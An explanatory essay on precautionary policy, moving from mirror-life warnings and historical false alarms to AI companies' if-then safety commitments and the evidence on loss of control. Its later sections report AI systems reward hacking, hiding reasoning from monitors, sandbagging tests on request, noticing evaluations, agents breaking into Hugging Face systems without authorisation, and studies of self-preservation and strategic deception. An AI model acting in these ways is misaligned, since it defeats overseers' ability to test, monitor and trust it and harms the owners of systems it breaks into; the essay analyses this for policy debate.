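Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use only one form of each, such as right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists can make some of the mirror-image molecules, and a few laboratories have said they would like to build a whole mirror cell, which nobody can do yet.

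In December 2024, 38 researchers from 10 countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect them. If so, mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections and spread through the environment.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say experts think mirror life could be possible within the next few decades. They see few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. In that case there would be almost no warning, and any plan to wait for it would fail. They therefore want the United States to start now on the measures that take longest, such as laws and treaties. They also want it to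 promise not to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying.

Unlike Szilard, Kalra and colleagues oppose secrecy. They argue that it would breed mistrust and would not work, since laboratories around the world have the materials and skills. They favour open cooperation, especially with China, and warn against statements that could start a race.

Biologists disagree about how strong the case is. The title of Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that statement. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, records more doubt. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing, and another that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism that could reproduce.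 A third considered it premature to choose measures to reduce the risk. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of people who wrote the original warning, requested the workshop, so it was not set up as a gathering of sceptics.

Participants also discussed which research to restrict. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and one speaker thought they carried few risks. A ban on all of them would therefore hold back drug development and prevent little harm. Another speaker suggested stopping before anyone makes a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because it might lead to something that copies itself.

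The warning has led to meetings, strategies and proposed limits. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. It is far too early to say whether any of this will work. Even the best result would be hard to recognise, because if nobody ever builds a mirror cell, we won't learn whether it would have been dangerous.

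### Alarms that were wrong

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and famine has become rarer. One reason is that plant breeders had already developed much higher-yielding wheat, which Indian farmers began to plant widely in the mid-1960s.

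Ehrlich specified what would cause the catastrophe he predicted, how it would happen and when, and he was still wrong. How precisely a danger is described doesn't settle whether it is real.

Some of the proposed remedies were also harmful. Ehrlich supported a plan to stop sending food to countries considered beyond saving, including India. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure or by force. Ehrlich is not solely to blame for that campaign, because fear of overpopulation was much older and more widespread than his book. But the campaign shows how much damage people can do when they are sure a catastrophe is coming.

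One famous mistake does not show how common such mistakes are. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, tried to count them. They collected 88 cases in which critics had claimed that regulators, mostly in health and the environment, had overreacted. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list breaks down as follows:

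| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Cox (2007) had already criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox writes that the earlier version sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical links as proven causes.

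The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely show that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. If half of the 32 unsettled cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on them, false alarms would rise from 4 to 20.

It makes sense for a study of regulation to leave out alarms that regulators ignored, but doing so also leaves out other harms caused by worry. British health officials never restricted the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, but many frightened parents refused it and vaccination rates fell.

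The review took its 88 cases from critics' complaints, mostly in a few publications, so it also does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. Hansen and Tickner say that mistaken precautions are rare compared with mistaken inaction, but they did not count both kinds of error in the same sample. They admit that other researchers might classify some of the cases differently.

One of the four cases they accept, the US response to a new strain of influenza in 1976, was expensive. That January, the strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that people should "gamble on the side of caution."

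One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others rejected this because they thought the pandemic would spread before the stored vaccine could be handed out. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began.

The pandemic never came. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. The disorder was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme, and probably about as much again on the lawsuits that followed.

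Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what officials knew. That may be true of making the vaccine, but storing it would have let officials stop before they exposed anyone to its side effects. While they waited, they could also have vaccinated the people at highest risk or prepared to distribute the vaccine. The case against acting early is strongest when the action itself can hurt people and officials cannot undo it.

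The sociologist Allan Mazur counted far more false alarms. He examined 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' review *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings were more likely to be valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government agents or campaign groups. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

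If 18 warnings in 31 are valid, a precaution that works is worth its cost on average when the harm it prevents is at least 1.7 times that cost. But these warnings were about particular products and pollutants, and predictions of global catastrophe may be right far less often. If only one in 1,000 were right, the harm prevented would have to be at least 1,000 times the cost. Research or a telescope might meet that standard, but a permanent ban on a useful technology might not.

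### Missing cases

All of these counts leave out warnings that nobody remembers. Suppose people give 100 early warnings of disaster, of which 10 are right. Others act on half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, and acting always prevents the disaster. Five disasters will still happen, and historians will find that people ignored a warning before each one. Ignoring warnings will seem to always be a mistake, even though 45 of the 50 ignored warnings were wrong.

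No disaster followed the other 95 warnings. In 5 of these cases early action prevented a disaster, in 45 it was unnecessary, and in 45 people rightly did nothing. It is hard to tell the first two groups apart in hindsight, and hardly anyone will remember the third.

The Y2K bug shows how hard it can be to tell a successful precaution from an unnecessary one. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing computers, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers had found and fixed many real faults, so some of the work was clearly necessary. But countries that had done much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

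People are also more likely to remember those who turned out to be right. If fission did not exist, Szilard's patent would be one of many forgotten speculations. Wellerstein notes that popular accounts make Szilard look more far-sighted than he was by leaving out his mistakes. Cases of delay, such as tobacco and fossil fuels, are similarly easy to remember because the harm arrived.

A fairer test would start with a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. Mazur came close by taking a list that another researcher published in 1977 and judging its warnings a generation later. But that list includes only warnings that had become public controversies, so it still misses those that attracted no attention.

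People can make such a record for dangers that are still uncertain. Participants in the mirror biology workshop proposed testing how immune systems respond to mirror-image proteins, which would not require a living mirror cell. If researchers first wrote down which results would raise or lower their concern, they could learn about the danger without waiting for a disaster. Others could later check whether the warning had been a good one.

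## How vague AI risks are turned into rules for action

Several AI companies already write down in advance which test results would worry them and what they will do if they get one. Someone first has to turn a broad fear, such as "AI could help kill a great many people," into something a test can detect.

### From a worry to a rule

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers, was an early attempt to make fears about AI more specific. Much of the discussion at the time was about superintelligence, which nobody could experiment on. Amodei and colleagues asked how an ordinary learning machine might cause an accident, and used a cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If its makers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera, a problem known as reward hacking.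 Researchers could build small versions of these problems and test remedies. They have since found reward hacking in language models.

This gave researchers something to study, but it didn't tell anyone when to act. A rule for action takes four steps, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates with biological weapons:

1. Write a threat model. Someone with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen, cannot get the laboratory work right, and asks an AI model what is going wrong.
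2. Choose a measurable sign. The model gives such a person real help that the tools available in 2021 would not have given.
3. Test for it. Experts write questions about five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, and put them to a version of the model that hardly ever refuses to answer.
4. Agree on the response. OpenAI will not release the model until it has strong safeguards against misuse and tighter security.

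OpenAI has two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the upper one, Critical, also needs them during development. For AI that speeds up AI research, one Critical sign is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. This is roughly Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario, restated as a measurable rate of progress. This sign would come late, because after three months at that pace the company would already have made fifteen months' progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI therefore also accepts an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

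A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and safeguards take three months to build. The company has to start building at 65. If it first needs a month to run the tests and discuss the results, it has to start testing at 60.

Rules of this kind are usually called if-then commitments, after Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Each is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign of danger appears. In one of Karnofsky's examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get it to do so. People who disagree about whether or how soon this will happen can make the same promise, because it requires little of them until the sign appears. It also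 suits anyone who, like Hanson, expects danger to appear in a concrete form first. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, which had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

### When the sign appeared

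In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before. The company's policy required these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it added filters to block dangerous answers and made the model harder to steal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says several companies took extra precautions that year for the same reason.

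A precautionary rule that applies whenever "we cannot rule it out" requires very little evidence of danger. This standard works here because the danger is narrow and the response is moderate, but a company that applied it to every vague fear would never release anything.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, which removed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model the company has rated Critical. OpenAI released it with additional safeguards on 3 September, less than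 four weeks after the first announcement.

A company therefore slowed down a valuable product after its tests gave a result that it had defined as dangerous more than a year earlier. That is some evidence that if-then commitments can work, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution came from the rule and how much from a recent security breach. During a test of hacking skills, agents running on a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, but maintained that its new precautions were not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

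OpenAI also did less than a strict reading of its rule would require. The framework says to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI halted some of the work, continued some under tighter controls, and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established way to check such a decision before release.

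### Risks that drop off the list

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. Someone must be able to describe a plausible route to the harm and measure the ability that would make it possible. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

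These conditions are sensible for a testing programme, which needs tests it can run. But whether researchers can measure a danger depends on how far their work has got, not on how much harm the danger would do. If a company ranks dangers partly by how easy they are to test, it will give less attention to some because they are poorly understood.

OpenAI tries to reduce this problem with a second list, its Research Categories, for dangers that need more study before they can have thresholds. Four of the five concern ways people might lose control of an AI. It might carry out long tasks without direction, deliberately do badly on tests, copy itself and resist shutdown, or undermine its safeguards. If a model is rated High for one of the main dangers, OpenAI also requires a report on whether the model might act against its makers' intentions. But OpenAI has not set any test result for self-copying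 that would by itself stop a release. The fifth category, nuclear and radiological weapons, is on the list partly because researchers cannot study nuclear weapons fully without classified information.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original version rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI decided that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the solution had to come from society at large. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that needing society's help does not excuse a company from doing its own part.

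The law has since required OpenAI to address some of the dangers it removed from its own list. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and this framework covers both harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### Tests that fall behind the models

Even a good test for a danger may not stay useful for long. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A perfect score can show that a model has reached a threshold, but not how far past it the model is.

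Models can also detect when they are being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, this became more common in 2025 and could cause tests to miss dangerous abilities. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls this a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. Now suppose half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise that they are being tested and hide the ability. The test then detects only 40% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 20%.

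Developers can partly make up for this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this check has become less reliable too, because Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it saw this behaviour mainly when researchers asked for it, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. A model may behave better while becoming harder to check, and people then have to rely more on its good behaviour.

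Closer monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company in a close race has a reason to look for cheaper ways to keep its promises, or to change the promises.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

OpenAI had once said that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but it replaced that policy in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The new version allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, remain more careful than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026, with Astra close to the Critical level, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. It had always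 expected to do so before any model reached that level, but it still used the 2025 version to approve Astra's release.

Anthropic made a bigger change. Its early policy set out the safeguards it had to have in place at each level of danger. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from its own plans. Those plans consist mainly of a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Version 3.4, in force from July, has the same structure. Anthropic describes the goals as "subject to change," though it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to meet them.

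*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends the changes. It says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for people coming to see the policy as a promise to stop alone if necessary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep.

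GovAI is probably right that an empty promise is worse than none, because people plan around it. But much of the appeal of an if-then commitment is that it settles the response before money is at stake. If a company can change the response once the warning sign is close, the sceptics and worriers who both signed up to the commitment have agreed on much less than they thought.

A company may have good reasons to change a threshold. One that wrote its rules in 2023 knew far less about these models than it does now, and some of the old tests were probably poor. One way to tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding is to have someone outside the company judge it. Anthropic took a step toward this in April 2026, when it gave a trust that oversees the company the power to approve who reviews its risk reports. California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow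 them, but a developer may still revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### How much evidence to demand

If-then commitments work best for dangers that people can test for. For other dangers, people disagree about how much evidence governments should have before making rules. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as the evidence dilemma. The report makes no policy recommendations, and people with opposing views on the question helped write it.

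Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence of a risk before governments take strong measures against it. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 15 other researchers argued that a government should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting a policy that commits it heavily. Members of Congress who opposed the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed similarly said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

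*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) answers that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, for example, the company never released a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A clean record can mislead too, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine flights before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

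Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence," and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They set these beside a 2024 letter about AI and invite readers to guess which is which. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company affiliations that the article did not list. A note added to the article later acknowledged that some such affiliations existed, without naming them.

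The comparison shows that people can demand proof in order to delay, but it doesn't show that demanding proof is wrong in this case. By 1965 many studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had reported the link in 1964, so the doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. People who asked for better proof of the famines Ehrlich predicted would have been right, even though they would have sounded much like that doctor.

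Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of the risks can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

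Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that governments could take. Governments could, for example, require developers to register their most advanced models, let independent experts assess them, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. They could also protect employees who report violations. By Casper and colleagues' count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures in February 2025, and the UK and the United States had fully adopted one each. Several governments have since taken steps toward such measures, and US states such as California and New York have passed laws that draw on AI companies' frameworks.

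One objection is that these steps would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large companies have already promised to take many of them. That is a good answer for a registration form, but a thorough outside assessment costs much more, and they do not estimate how much. Another objection is that the information might lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is a proper use of evidence.

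The two camps are closer on process rules than the argument about tobacco suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a registry and incident reports, though they did not say what role regulators should have in either. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether governments should require these steps now.

Even if nobody knows which models are dangerous, such rules need a criterion for which ones they cover. Casper and colleagues defend using a model's cost or the computing power that went into it, although both are poor guides to danger, because filling in an unnecessary form does a company little harm. The choice of measure would matter much more under a proposal OpenAI made at the end of November 2026. OpenAI suggested common limits on AI capabilities, which a company could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει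 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

Such a limit would cover dangers that nobody has described yet, because it does not depend on a threat model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's own figures. Such a rough measure is a weak basis for deciding who has to stop, though it may be good enough to decide who files a report.

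In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They reject the expectation that superintelligence will remake society, but they also oppose defending the status quo and urge institutional reform. They consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

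Resilience, like capability-based planning, suits an unclear danger because it helps in many different crises. A hospital that can keep running without its computers is better prepared for a cyberattack, whoever or whatever launches it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made resilience a main heading of their research priorities in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. But resilience helps only those who survive the initial harm, so it is a weak safeguard against the risk that people might permanently lose control of AI.

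### How good the evidence on loss of control is

That fear is also the hardest to test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. Some studies dealt with several properties, so the findings in the table add up to more than 19.

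| Property | What it means | Findings for / against | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plans and acts on its own | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Makes and maintains copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learns a goal that its makers did not intend | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
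| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its makers reward it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleads people to get a result | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible," meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws, not that the danger is unlikely. No study earned the top rating for whether its results would hold in the real world. Most of the studies of deception, for example, gave the model a goal and pushed it strongly towards deceiving someone, so they provide little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted. In one study of reward hacking, models trained on easily exploited tasks later rewrote their own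 rewards in less than 1% of trials, but further training did not stop this behaviour.

The verdicts depend on how strict the raters are. Stricter scoring makes six of the eight properties "speculative," while more generous scoring makes agency and deception "highly plausible." The researchers also picked studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. Uuk and two of the other five authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, so the restrained verdict is to their credit.

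The paper's evidence is also out of date, since it appeared in October 2026 but the studies only cover models released up to mid-2025. The finding against situational awareness looks especially dated now that models often notice when people are testing them. The Hugging Face breach happened on real systems. The agents were cheating on a hacking test rather than seeking power, but the breach shows that agents can take harmful steps that nobody authorised.

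Uuk and colleagues think that evidence about loss of control may always look weaker than evidence about simpler dangers. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps novices with dangerous laboratory work by giving it to one group and not another and comparing the results. But to show that an AI can escape and survive in the wild, they would have to let one try. Loss of control might also require several abilities at once, while most tests examine them one at a time. Companies have often replaced a model by the time researchers finish a careful study of it. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not expect the same quality of evidence for every kind of risk.

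This is reasonable, but it could go too far. If people explain away every weak result as a limit of what they can safely test, no result will ever count against the danger. The researchers avoid this by using weak evidence to argue for better tests and more monitoring, not for short-term alarm. Test results can also be reassuring. When OpenAI gave models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Astra's predecessor tried to do so in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That should make people somewhat less worried about Astra, but the result is less reassuring because Astra is also better at evading its monitors.

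### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

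OpenAI's pauses in August followed a breach and an alarming test result, so the danger was already concrete. Amodei acted without a new event of that kind, which is what people who oppose waiting have been asking for. But Anthropic's delay was voluntary, and the company could decide not to delay next time.

The delay would also postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a December estimate by the AI Futures Project. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the decision does not bind any other company. The estimate does not cover what Anthropic's staff might achieve in those six weeks. If they find a serious weakness in the company's security or a better way to align the next model, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.
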